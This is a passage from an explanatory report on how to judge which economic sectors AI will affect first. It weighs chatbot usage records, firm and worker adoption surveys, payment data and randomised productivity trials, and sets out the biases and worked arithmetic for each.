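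Comparisons between countries have a similar limit. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) used a different set of exposure scores, from the ILO, and found that countries with more exposed workforces used Claude and ChatGPT more and, by Microsoft's figures, had a larger share of working-age people using generative AI of any kind. That test isn't circular, but the share of white-collar workers explained 91% of the variation in countries' exposure, so the result is little help in predicting whether finance will change before professional services.

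### Who the users are

Yin and Ogut compared the occupations behind Claude conversations with the US workforce. Computer and mathematical jobs make up 3.4% of employment but account for 32% of consumer conversations and 52% of enterprise conversations, which reach Claude through the API.

| Occupational group | Share of US employment | Share of consumer Claude use | Share of enterprise Claude use |
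|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 51.7% |
| Arts, design and media | 1.4% | 10.4% | 5.2% |
| Education and library | 5.8% | 13.5% | 3.1% |
| Office and administrative support | 11.8% | 9.4% | 17.6% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 6.2% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

*Claude data from February 2026, from Yin and Ogut.*

Programming suits AI, so some of this imbalance reflects real differences in how useful AI is, but some is specific to Claude, which Anthropic has sold heavily to programmers through its coding tool, Claude Code. Computing is much less dominant in other companies' data. Microsoft's applicability scores put sales occupations (0.292) almost level with computer and mathematical ones (0.295), which would move retail trade up a sector ranking. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports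 that computer tasks were only 6.7% of US work requests to ChatGPT, while decision-making was 21.6%. OpenAI's categories differ from Anthropic's, though probably not by enough to explain the gap.

The mix of users also changes over time. Between the Claude data for December 2024 and those for February 2026, 41.8% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking, although the two rankings were strongly correlated (0.85).

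### How the choice of platform changes the results

Yin and Ogut tested how much the source of usage data matters by running the same employment analysis repeatedly and changing only that source. They used 13.1 million observations from US census records for 2015 to 2024 to estimate how employment changed after ChatGPT's release in more exposed occupations compared with less exposed ones.

An increase in exposure of one standard deviation was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points in the earliest consumer data from Claude and 0.22 points in the latest, 1.9 times as large. All the other platform measures gave results between these two, except the versions that Yin and Ogut had corrected for the mix of users. A formal test narrowly failed to reject the hypothesis that the true employment effect was the same for every measure, but it did reject the same hypothesis for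 wages and labour-force participation.

Yin and Ogut rebuilt observed exposure separately from consumer and enterprise data and got different estimates of its effect on employment. The consumer data gave a fall of 0.08 to 0.10 points. The enterprise data gave a rise of 0.02 to 0.06 points, but none of those estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero. Yin and Ogut attribute the difference to the users' different occupations, since the model and the matching software were the same. Businesses also use the API for different tasks, which could account for part of the difference.

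None of these numbers is a reliable estimate of what AI did to jobs. For six of the ten measures, employment in more and less exposed occupations was already following different trends before ChatGPT was released. The comparison still shows that a forecaster who relies on one company's records could have reached a noticeably different answer with another's.

### Correcting for the mix of users

A researcher can partly correct for a platform's mix of users by reweighting each occupation's usage-based score. The researcher divides the occupation's share of conversations by its share of employment, then divides the score by that ratio.

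Suppose programmers are 2% of workers and produce 20% of conversations, a ratio of 10. Clerks are 10% of workers and produce 5% of conversations, a ratio of 0.5. AI can in fact speed up 60% of programmers' work and 40% of clerks' work. An index that multiplies exposure by how over-represented each group is would give:

programmers: 10 × 0.60 = 6.0

clerks: 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.2

Programmers appear 30 times as exposed as clerks. Dividing each score by its ratio restores the values of 0.60 for programmers and 0.40 for clerks, which still puts programmers first, but at only 1.5 times the exposure of clerks.

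Yin and Ogut found that this correction shrank the estimated employment effects by 42% to 93%. They also applied it to a link that Massenkoff and McCrory had reported between observed exposure and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' job growth projections for 2024 to 2034.

| Index | Outcome | Original estimate | After reweighting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Employment after ChatGPT | −0.19 | −0.11 | 42% |
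| Observed exposure | Employment after ChatGPT | −0.14 | −0.01 | 93% |
| Observed exposure | Projected job growth, 2024–34 | −0.70 | −0.38 | 45% |

*Change in percentage points for an increase in exposure of one standard deviation, from Yin and Ogut.*

The correction may be too strong for observed exposure. It suits an index whose scores rise in proportion to the number of conversations. Yin and Ogut describe observed exposure as weighted by conversation shares, but according to Massenkoff and McCrory, further use does not raise a task's score once the task has 100 uses. With a ratio of 10, reweighting would cut the programmers' score from 0.75 to 0.075, even though the extra conversations had not inflated it tenfold.

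The rankings fit this explanation. Before reweighting, statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries were among the most exposed occupations. Afterwards, customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers ranked highest. These occupations are very large but produce few conversations for their size, so dividing by the ratio raises their scores sharply. A sector ranking built on the reweighted scores would probably favour retail trade over professional services, and part of that change would come from the arithmetic. It is safer to calculate both rankings and put more trust in the results they share.

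The job growth figures are official projections, not outcomes, so a correlation with them shows only that an index agrees with another forecast. Massenkoff and McCrory note that the Bureau's past projections added little to a simple extension of existing trends. The direction of the correlation also depends on the measure used. When Yin and Ogut replaced observed exposure with workers' own reports of using AI, higher use was associated with projected growth 1.67 points faster.

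There is less evidence on what has happened to jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. They did find that workers aged 22 to 25 became about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, but this result was barely statistically significant.

### What reweighting can't fix

Reweighting corrects for which occupations use a chatbot, but not for which tasks people bring to it. Suppose tasks that AI can speed up make up only 40% of the work of the clerks in the example but 80% of their conversations, because they mostly use the chatbot for the work it does best. Their score becomes 0.5 × 0.80, or 0.40, and reweighting doubles it to 0.80, which wrongly ranks clerks above programmers.

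Scientists' use of Claude illustrates the size of this problem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions and 48.1% of their Claude Code sessions, but an estimated 27.6% of their working time. The records therefore overstated data analysis's share of working time by about a fifth for Claude and three quarters for Claude Code. To correct for this, researchers would need to know how workers in every occupation divide their time between the same tasks, but Yin and Ogut report that no representative survey measures this.

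A chatbot company's records also leave out work that people do with other products. Mouchel and colleagues note that lawyers often use services designed for legal work. The records would also leave out a doctor whose records system drafts notes with another company's model. In the data that Yin and Ogut compiled, healthcare practitioners produce about half as many consumer Claude conversations as their share of employment would suggest, and office staff produce about four fifths as many. Yet in a survey of workers from late 2024, 30.2% of healthcare practitioners used generative AI at work, compared with 18.5% of office staff. Some of the difference could come from how often each group uses AI, but a low rank for health care in Claude's records is weak evidence that the sector uses little AI. Reweighting can't correct a score of zero, because zero divided by any ratio is still zero.

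### Where the records are most useful

Records of use show what people did, whereas surveys rely on what people remember and ratings on what experts think people could do. The records are detailed enough to cover hundreds of occupations, for which most surveys have too few respondents. They also show changes quickly. Anthropic, which now samples conversations continuously, saw tax questions rise on 14 April 2026 to eight times their May average. In ChatGPT, according to Rijo, requests for advice grew from 5.5% to 9.0% of US work use within a year.

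The records can also show how deeply people use AI. In Anthropic's June release, the typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while the typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human request.

Data by sector are still scarce. OpenAI can sort its business customers by industry, which avoids the uncertain step from tasks to occupations to sectors. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, which covers use up to mid-2026, ranks eight industries and finds that the order depends on the measure. Arts, entertainment and recreation led in adoption of ChatGPT, while professional and scientific services led in adoption of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other multi-step work. The rankings cover only OpenAI's customers in each industry.

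Differences between industries were small among typical customers and much larger among the heaviest users. The top tenth of firms generated 11.7 times as much AI output per active user as typical firms in information and technology, and 5.3 times as much in manufacturing. Forecasts about a sector's leading firms may therefore need a different ranking from forecasts about its typical firms.

The same records show how quickly use can spread to new kinds of work. After February 2026, the number of weekly Codex users grew 108-fold in legal work and fivefold in engineering. Growth that fast usually starts from a small base, so it doesn't mean that lawyers now use Codex more than engineers do. OpenAI also counts users by their function within a company, so many of the legal users may be in-house lawyers at banks or manufacturers, whose work belongs to those sectors and not to professional services.

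## Reading surveys of AI adoption by sector

At the end of 2025, three careful surveys put AI adoption in the United States at 18%, 41% and 78%. They measured different things, asked different questions and reached different people. These differences affect some sectors more than others, so the choice of survey can change a sector's rank as well as its reported adoption rate.

### Why three surveys gave 18%, 41% and 78%

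| Survey | Date | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) | December 2025 | Firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) | November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU) | November 2025 | Workers whose firm uses AI, whether or not they use it themselves | 78% |

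*Rates from Allen.*

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the RPS, an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64. Between 5,000 and 6,000 people answer its AI questions each quarter. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs the SBU, a monthly panel of senior executives, and 1,032 of them answered its AI questions.

The executives who answer the SBU work at much larger firms than most of those that answer BTOS. Allen reports that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms, 90% of BTOS respondents and 38% of SBU respondents. Firms with at least 250 employees are under 1% of all firms but employ 56% of workers. The SBU needs many of these large firms in its sample because it estimates the share of workers whose firm uses AI.

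Allen thinks the 60-point gap between BTOS and the SBU is probably due mainly to differences in what the surveys count and which firms they sample. But weighting by employment raises the figure in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* only from 18% to 32%, which accounts for 14 of the 60 points.

Another 24 points come from the SBU's broad definition of AI: 54% of workers were at firms that used large language models, and another 24% were at firms that reported only other technologies, such as machine learning or robotics. That leaves 22 points, between 32% and 54%, for differences in wording, in who answers, and in which firms take part. The split is rough because the BTOS figure covers every kind of AI, while the 54% covers only large language models.

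The 41% from the RPS provides a check on the other two figures. An employee who uses AI at work must work at a firm where somebody uses AI, so the share of workers at AI-using firms should be at least as high as the share of workers who use it themselves. The SBU figure is at least that high, but the employment-weighted BTOS figure is only 32%.

One explanation is that managers don't count employees' use of chatbots on their own initiative as use by the firm. The Census Bureau therefore added a separate question on whether employees had used AI for any work task in the past six months. The rate rose to 23% of firms, or 41% when weighted by employment. The weighted rate equals the RPS figure but should be well above it, because few firms have AI users in every job. The RPS also covers government employees, whom BTOS leaves out, but the most likely explanation is that many managers still don't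 know whether their staff use AI.

### How weighting can reverse the order of two sectors

Suppose sector C has 100 firms. Ninety have 10 workers each, and 9 of those firms use AI. The other ten have 500 workers each, and 8 of those firms use AI. Sector D also has 100 firms, all with 10 workers, and 30 of them use AI.

In sector C, 17 of 100 firms use AI. Nine of them have 10 workers each and eight have 500 each, so together they employ 4,090 of the sector's 5,900 workers, or 69%. In sector D, the adoption rate is 30% whether firms are counted equally or weighted by employment. Sector C therefore trails D when firms are counted equally but leads when they are weighted by employment.

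Neither rate shows how many people use AI. If only head-office staff have licences at sector C's AI-using firms, perhaps a tenth of the workers there use it. At sector D's AI-using firms, which might be small design studios, perhaps four fifths do. The share of all workers who use AI would then be about 7% in C (409 of 5,900) and 24% in D (240 of 1,000), so D again has the higher rate.

| Measure | Sector C | Sector D |
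|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 17% | 30% |
| Workers at firms that use AI | 69% | 30% |
| Workers who use AI themselves | 7% | 24% |

A software company that sells to businesses one at a time would want the first row. The second row is closer to an upper limit on how many people have access to AI at work, which is how Allen describes the SBU figure. The third row is the best guide to how much work AI could already be changing.

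### Wording, knowledge and social pressure

The BTOS asks one general yes-or-no question about AI use in the past two weeks. The RPS asks "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and doesn't specify a time period or a minimum amount of use. The SBU asks executives which technologies on a list their firm uses: text generation with large language models, visual content creation, data processing with machine learning, image processing with machine learning, robotics, autonomous vehicles, or something else.

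A list probably raises the rate because it reminds people of uses they would not have thought of as AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate in *Mind the Gap* how much BTOS misses. They used a European Union survey in which firms report which of eight specific technologies they use and then what they use each one for. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services predicts the share using it for any purpose. They applied that relationship to the 7% of US firms that used AI in production in early 2025 and projected that 34% used it for any purpose. When BTOS began covering use in any business function in November 2025, the measured rate was 17%.

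The European survey leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees, but Bick and colleagues found a similar gap when they excluded those firms from BTOS too. The projection is still uncertain because only two of the European countries had a higher rate of production use than the US, which puts the US near the edge of the data.

Definitions can also favour particular sectors. The SBU's list includes robotics without specifying that the robots use AI, so a factory with conventional robots could count as a user. *A.I. Adoption in America* (2024) counted firms that used at least one AI-related technology in production in 2017, and found a rate of roughly 12% in both manufacturing and information. By the end of 2025, the BTOS rate was 37% in information and still only about 12% in manufacturing. Chatbots, which suit office work better than factory work, must explain some of the gap, but the definition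 of AI had also changed.

Respondents also differ in how much they know. Yotzov and colleagues, who analysed the SBU and similar panels in three other countries, argue that senior executives have the best view of AI use at their own firms. BTOS doesn't specify who should reply. In late 2025, about 10 to 11% of its respondents answered "do not know". Even if all their firms used AI, the BTOS rate would rise only to about 29%. But an unknown number of uninformed respondents may have answered "no".

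Evidence from Germany suggests that respondents' lack of knowledge is not the main reason for the gap. The European survey is aimed at the person in charge of information technology, who should know what the firm uses, yet it found AI in only 26% of German firms, compared with 65% in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues. Bick and colleagues suggest that the second figure is higher partly because large firms seem to be over-represented, at least in the US panel. They also suggest that some executives may count personal use as company use, because they answer questions about their own AI use before questions about the firm's.

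Social pressure could lead survey respondents to understate or overstate their use of AI. Allen suggests that when chatbots were new, firms and employees may have under-reported AI use because companies were worried about security. More recently, executives may have felt pressure to present their firms as efficient users of AI. Nobody has measured either effect by sector, but bank employees might still hide their use of unapproved tools, and software executives might be reluctant to admit that their firms don't use AI.

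### Who answers BTOS

The BTOS sample has about 1.2 million businesses with employees, split into six panels. Each panel gets the survey once every 12 weeks, so a firm receives it four or five times in a year before the Census Bureau draws a new sample. The sample covers the country well, but about nine in ten businesses don't reply. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports a response rate of around 10%, or about 117,000 businesses, from November 2025 to February 2026, when the Bureau added extra questions on AI.

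A low response rate causes bias if AI users are more or less likely to reply than other firms. Suppose 18% of firms use AI, and 12% of users reply but only 10% of non-users do. Users then make up 0.18 × 0.12 / (0.18 × 0.12 + 0.82 × 0.10) of the replies, which is 20.8%. This small difference adds almost three percentage points to the measured adoption rate, and the published standard errors would not show it. BTOS asks mostly about revenue, hiring and prices, so interest in AI probably has less influence on who replies than it would in a survey about AI alone.

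Sector rates also vary by chance from one survey to the next. In early 2026, for example, the rate for health care went from 21.6% to 18.6% and back to 21.8% in three successive surveys two weeks apart, according to Kent Applied's record of the Census figures. Each survey goes to a different panel of firms, so an average of six successive surveys covers the whole sample once and varies much less. If a sector's rate has a standard error of 3 points in one survey, the standard error of a six-survey average is about 3/√6, or 1.2 points.

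Averaging several surveys can establish differences between sectors that are too small to establish from one. The information sector's 5.8-point lead over finance in May 2026 could have been chance. If the lead averaged 5.8 points over six surveys, its standard error would be about 1.7 points, and a 90% interval would run from roughly 3 to 9 points.

### Two changes to the BTOS question

Since November 2025, BTOS has counted AI use in any business function, not just in production. A manufacturer that used AI only to write advertisements could reasonably have answered no before the change but should answer yes now.

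Among the five large sectors that Allen examined, manufacturing had the largest proportional rise, at 159%, and professional services had the smallest, at 47%. In percentage points, professional services rose more, by 10.6 points (from about 23% to 33%) compared with 7.5 for manufacturing. The gap between the two sectors widened from 18 points to 21, but the ratio of the professional services rate to the manufacturing rate fell from nearly five to less than three. Someone who overlooked the change in wording could use these figures to argue either that manufacturing was catching up or that it was falling behind.

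The national AI adoption rate rose from about 10% in September to 17.3% in November, according to the Economic Innovation Group. Almost none of that jump can have been real growth, because the rate had grown by 3.9 points over the previous year, a pace that would have added less than one point in two months.

The survey's examples also seem to have changed when it switched to the term "Super Intelligence" in October 2026. The December 2025 wording that Willison quotes lists machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition, while the new list describes everyday uses, such as customer service agents and generative tools for marketing, product design or coding. The unfamiliar name might lead some firms to answer no, but the more concrete examples might help others recognize tools they use and answer yes.

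So far the net effect of the change in wording looks small. Kent Applied's record shows a national rate of 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. The rate had been rising by about 0.3 points per survey, so those two figures were about 0.7 and 0.2 points below trend. There was a larger drop, of 1.4 points, between two surveys in early 2026 with no change in wording. The effect could still be larger in particular sectors, and it will take several more surveys to find out.

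### Sector rates from firms and workers

BTOS and the RPS give very different levels of use but almost the same order of sectors.

| Sector | Firms that use AI (BTOS, end of 2025) | Workers who use generative AI (RPS, November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 70% |
| Professional services | 33% | 62% |
| Finance and insurance | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate, rental and leasing | 24% | 58% |
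| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% |
| Manufacturing | 12% | 40% |
| Accommodation and food services | 8% | 21% |

*From Allen. The manufacturing rates are approximate, calculated from the changes he reports.*

Only professional services and finance swap places, and they are close together in both surveys. The agreement is useful because the surveys have different respondents and weaknesses. Bick and colleagues found a similar pattern across 12 sectors in several countries, with a correlation of 0.75 between worker and firm adoption.

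The gap between sectors depends much more on the survey. The information sector's adoption rate is almost three times wholesale trade's among firms, but only about one and a half times among workers. Wholesale staff may use chatbots that their managers don't know about or don't count, or large wholesalers may employ most of the AI users. A forecaster who looks only at BTOS could underestimate how much AI the lagging sectors already use.

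The RPS sector figures are also noisy. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* reports that use among professional services workers rose from 52.4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 69.5% a year later. For construction workers, it reports 42.8%, 51.4% and 43.5% in three successive quarters. If about 300 construction workers answer each quarter, a swing of 8 points is about two standard errors. With a dozen sectors in each release, about half of the releases would show a swing that large in at least one sector by chance.

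The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives more recent BTOS rates by sector, from the survey that closed on 3 May 2026. The share of businesses using AI was 39.7% in information, 33.9% in finance and about 14% in retail trade. The rates for information and finance were not significantly higher than in December. About 42% of businesses in information, 39% in finance and 17% in retail expected to use AI in the following six months.

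The national rate has since risen from 19.8% to 25.0%, so the May rates are probably several points too low for a forecast made in December 2026. The Bureau publishes new rates every two weeks. Up to May, use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. By early October, the average over six surveys was 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 21.1% for those with five to nine. If growth continues to come mainly from larger firms, use should grow fastest in sectors with many of them.

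### How deeply firms use AI

A sector with many AI users may still do most of its work as before. Bick and colleagues estimate that 43% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026, but that workers spent only 5.2% of all working hours using it.

Answers to the extra BTOS questions show similarly limited use within firms. Firms used AI in few business functions, and 65% used it for three or fewer tasks. The most common tasks for generative AI were writing or editing (85% of the firms using it), searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%). Adoption was much higher among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, at 50 to 60%.

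*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 66% of users relied on AI only to augment tasks, meaning that it helped employees with work they still did themselves. That percentage probably leaves out many users, because the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that 51.5% of AI-using businesses across the US chose "none of the above" when asked how AI affected employees' tasks. Both figures can be right if the 66% covers only businesses that reported some effect. In that case, about a third of all users only augment tasks, and about half report no effect on tasks.

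About one in ten businesses that used AI had replaced an employee's task with it, and 71% of those had replaced only a small number of tasks. AI replaced existing software or equipment more often, in 16% of businesses that used it.

How a firm uses AI seems to matter more for forecasting jobs than whether it uses any. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment. Reductions were more common among firms that used AI in more business functions or had invested in changing their operations. After accounting for those two factors, the researchers found no significant link between individual employees' use of AI and job cuts. These are correlations, so firms that were already planning to shrink may also have been the ones that reorganised around AI. They still suggest tracking how many business functions use AI in each sector, because a high rate of chatbot use among staff may be a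 poor predictor of job cuts.

### What executives expect AI to do

Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect so far, but their expectations for the next three years vary considerably by sector. In the UK, executives in information and communications expect AI to raise productivity by 2.8%, and those in administrative and support services expect 2.5%. The largest expected job losses are in wholesale and retail, at 2.0%, and accommodation and food, at 1.8%. Ranking sectors by expected job losses would therefore put different ones first than ranking them by expected productivity gains or current adoption.

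The answers from executives in accommodation and food are hard to reconcile. They expect much smaller productivity gains than executives in the information sector do. If AI raises sales per employee by less than 1.8% while cutting employment by 1.8%, total sales must fall. Either these firms expect AI to reduce their sales or, more likely, some executives did not check whether their answers were consistent.

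Yotzov and colleagues also had to turn broad answer categories into averages. Executives chose between no effect, a change of up to 5% and a change of more than 5%. The researchers counted a small change as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. About 12% of executives expected a large productivity gain. If those gains averaged 10% instead of 7.5%, the expected overall gain would rise from 1.4% to about 1.7%.

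These executives have a good record of predicting their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead. Isolating the effect of one technology over three years is harder, and their views are changing quickly. In early 2025, UK executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.8%. Less than a year later, they expected a cut of 1.4%. US employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%, whereas US executives expected a fall of 1.2%. Employees may know less about their firms' plans, or they may not want to predict that they will lose their own jobs.

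### The UK government's survey

A UK government survey found that 32% of businesses used AI in 2026, up from 16% in 2025. Its second wave consisted of 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample of businesses between 7 January and 21 April (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, 2026). In the Bank of England's executive panel, one of the four that Yotzov and colleagues used, the share was 71% at about the same time, up from 61% in early 2025.

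The two surveys differ in growth as well as level. Adoption doubled in the government's survey and rose by about a sixth in the Bank's, where it started at 61% and so could not have doubled. Growth rates are therefore a poor way to compare sectors, because adoption in a sector that starts near zero can double several times while gaining only a few percentage points.

The government's survey represents small businesses better than the executive panel does, but it has its own likely biases. Businesses interested in AI may be more willing to take a long call about it, and people may find it awkward to tell an interviewer they have fallen behind. The sample is also small for comparing sectors. If the interviews were spread evenly over 15 sectors, each would have about 234, and a rate of 32% would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish the information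 sector from construction but not from finance.

### Payment records

Payment records don't depend on what survey respondents know or admit. Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards and expense software, counts a customer as an AI adopter in any month it pays for an AI product or service. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that the Ramp AI Index covers more than 85,000 businesses and stood at 55.9% in September 2026.

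The index covers Ramp's customers, who chose a modern spending platform and are probably quicker than most firms to buy other software. It also counts subscriptions that nobody uses. But it misses free chatbots, AI built into other software, and anything a firm buys through another bank or card, which lowers its estimate of adoption. These errors don't predictably cancel out.

They can also change the order of sectors. The St. Louis Fed lists the industries in Ramp's data, from highest to lowest adoption, as information, finance, manufacturing, retail, health care, construction, and accommodation and food. Manufacturing and retail rank above health care in this list but below it in BTOS. Ramp's manufacturing customers may be unusually young or technical firms. Clinics may also get AI as part of their records software, which would not appear as a payment to an AI company.

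Payment records are better than surveys for spotting changes in demand. Ramp can see a purchase in the month it happens, and its definition of adoption doesn't depend on how a respondent interprets a question. A sudden rise in one sector is worth investigating even if the measured level of adoption is wrong, although the rise could also come from a change in Ramp's customers or in the list of AI companies it tracks.

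### Checks before using a sector figure

A forecaster can catch most of these problems by checking the following:

- **Who is in the denominator.** A rate can describe firms, workers at AI-using firms, or workers who use AI. It can also include or exclude people who didn't know. In North Carolina, 18.9% of businesses said yes and 10.4% didn't know. Leaving out the second group would raise the rate to 21.1%.
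- **The exact question on both dates.** If the wording, examples or list of technologies changed between two surveys, the difference between them is not growth. It is safer to start a new series at the change than to join the old and new figures.
- **What the date refers to.** The Census Bureau attaches its national rate of 19.8% to 3 May 2026, when it stopped collecting answers. Kent Applied attaches the same rate to 19 April, the last day the question covered. A forecast with a deadline has to say which date counts.
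- **How many respondents the sector has.** The national sample size reveals little about the error in a sector's rate. If the publisher gives no standard error, the number of respondents allows a rough calculation. For BTOS, six successive surveys give a better estimate than the latest one.
- **Who was left out.** McKinsey's 2026 survey found regular AI use at nearly nine in ten organisations, but 36% of its respondents worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Such a survey can't represent a sector made up mostly of small firms.
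- **Whether another kind of survey gives the same order.** If firms and workers both put one sector ahead of another, the ranking is fairly safe. If only payment records do, the forecaster should first look for something unusual about the customers.

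## Using productivity trials to judge where gains will come

Unlike exposure ratings, chat records and adoption surveys, a randomised trial can measure how much more people produce because they have AI, at least for one kind of work. Researchers choose at random who gets the AI tool, so any difference in output that is too large to be luck must come from the tool.

Without randomisation, firms that choose to use AI usually differ from other firms before they adopt it. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), a study of 5,414 multinational firms, found that early adopters of AI were already larger and hiring more people each month before the coding assistant GitHub Copilot came out. Simply comparing early adopters with other firms after the launch would credit AI with growth that was already under way.

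Workers' own estimates can also mislead, so a survey can show a gain where a trial shows a loss. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced software developers complete 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026), reports that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower.

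Most trials randomise workers or tasks, so they measure how fast people work. Some randomise customers or products to test a whole workflow, such as answering shoppers' questions. A few randomise firms and measure revenue.

### Early trials of individual workers

The 2023 trials found large gains on short tasks. In Imas's summary, ChatGPT helped 444 professionals write press releases and similar documents faster and better, and Copilot helped programmers build a small web server 55.8% faster. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked 25.1% faster with GPT-4 on tasks within the model's abilities, but on tasks beyond those abilities they did 19 percentage points worse than colleagues without AI.

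The best-known result from an actual workplace is for customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 support agents at a large software firm and found that an AI assistant raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by about 15%. The firm introduced the assistant in stages rather than through a randomised trial, and the researchers compared agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. The comparison is sound only if both groups' productivity would have followed the same trend without the assistant.

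Gains varied widely around the average. According to Imas, less experienced agents gained 30 to 35%, while highly skilled ones gained very little. If new staff gain 33% and experienced staff gain nothing, a call centre where half the staff are new gains about 16%, and one where a tenth are new gains about 3%. The same tool could therefore help more in a sector with high staff turnover.

The main early evidence for software comes from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026), which combines three randomised trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Developers who used an early version of Copilot, which suggested code as they typed, completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%. Peng (2024), who registered the trials, dates them from January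 2022 to May 2024.

The companies could randomise access to Copilot but not its use. To estimate the effect on users, researchers divide the effect of access by the resulting increase in the share of people using the tool. If access raises average output by 13% and leads half of people to use the tool, the gain per user is 26%. The difference between these two measures may partly explain why earlier estimates for two of the companies were lower. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that access to Copilot raised the number of proposed code changes by 12.9 to 21.8% at Microsoft and by 7.5 to 8.7% at Accenture. The effect of access already reflects low use, so a forecaster who multiplies it by an adoption rate counts low use twice.

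### Trials with AI agents

Current AI agents can write and test a whole change to a program, so the Copilot results are a poor guide to what developers gain now. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

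Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks for the same reason. If AI saves 60% of the time on a tenth of tasks and 4% on the rest, the true average saving is 9.6%, but if developers hold back that tenth, the trial measures only 4%. Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes time per task hard to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable". Trials in other occupations may become unreliable too once workers depend on AI.

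Larger studies of coding agents have not been randomised. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, used activity records from tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026. They estimate that engineers who started using Claude Code or a similar Copilot agent merged about 24% more code changes than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted throughout the four-month study. Microsoft's engineers had already had other versions of Copilot for several years, so the 24% is in addition to any gain from those tools.

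*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of an agent that did customer service work itself. The trial covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats at the Chinese shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. In the treatment group, the agent answered customers who had standard problems, while a worker supervised and stepped in when needed. Workers in the control group handled every chat themselves.

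Only 5.8% of chats were standard enough for the agent. Those chats became 16.8% shorter, the others 1.8% shorter, and the average chat 3.2% shorter. Multiplying the agent's share of chats by its saving gives 0.058 × 16.8%, or about 1.0%. Most of the overall gain seems to have come from chats the agent did not handle, because workers with fewer routine chats switched away from the difficult ones less often. Customers rated the agent's chats 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale, which would not show up in a count of minutes.

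These figures are also an uncertain guide to labour saved. Workers handled about three chats at a time, so the length of a chat doesn't measure the time a worker spends on it. The agent finished 35% of its chats without help, and those were 64.6% shorter than similar chats handled by people. When it met a problem it couldn't solve and a worker took over, the chat was 19.1% longer. A better agent would bring larger gains, since it could take on more chats and hand fewer back. The trial used a 2024 model, so the 3.2% is probably too low for a forecast made now.

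### Trials of workflows

A retailer may care more about how much it sells than how fast its staff work. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven randomised trials at one large online retail platform between September 2023 and June 2024. Each trial added generative AI to one workflow for a random group of consumers or, in one case, products. Prices and everything else stayed the same.

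A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought raised sales by 16.3%. Using AI to interpret search queries and to write product descriptions each raised sales by about 2 to 3%. The researchers detected no effect in advertising. Two other workflows had no detailed sales data. In those, AI raised the platform's success rate in disputes over refunded card payments by 15%, and translating live chats raised customer satisfaction by 5.2%.

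These differences depend heavily on what each control group had. Shoppers without the chatbot had nobody to ask before buying, so the 16.3% gain came from offering help where there had been none. A shop whose staff already answer such questions should expect less. In most of the other trials, AI replaced work that people had been doing reasonably well. A forecaster should therefore ask which tasks a sector's staff do now and which services it has not offered because they cost too much.

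A gain in one firm's sales can also overstate the gain to its sector. Some of the extra purchases may have replaced purchases at other shops, and the firm's advantage would shrink once those shops had chatbots too. Fang and colleagues accept that competition could offset the gains in the long run. They also can't rule out that some shoppers responded to the novelty.

### Trials of whole firms

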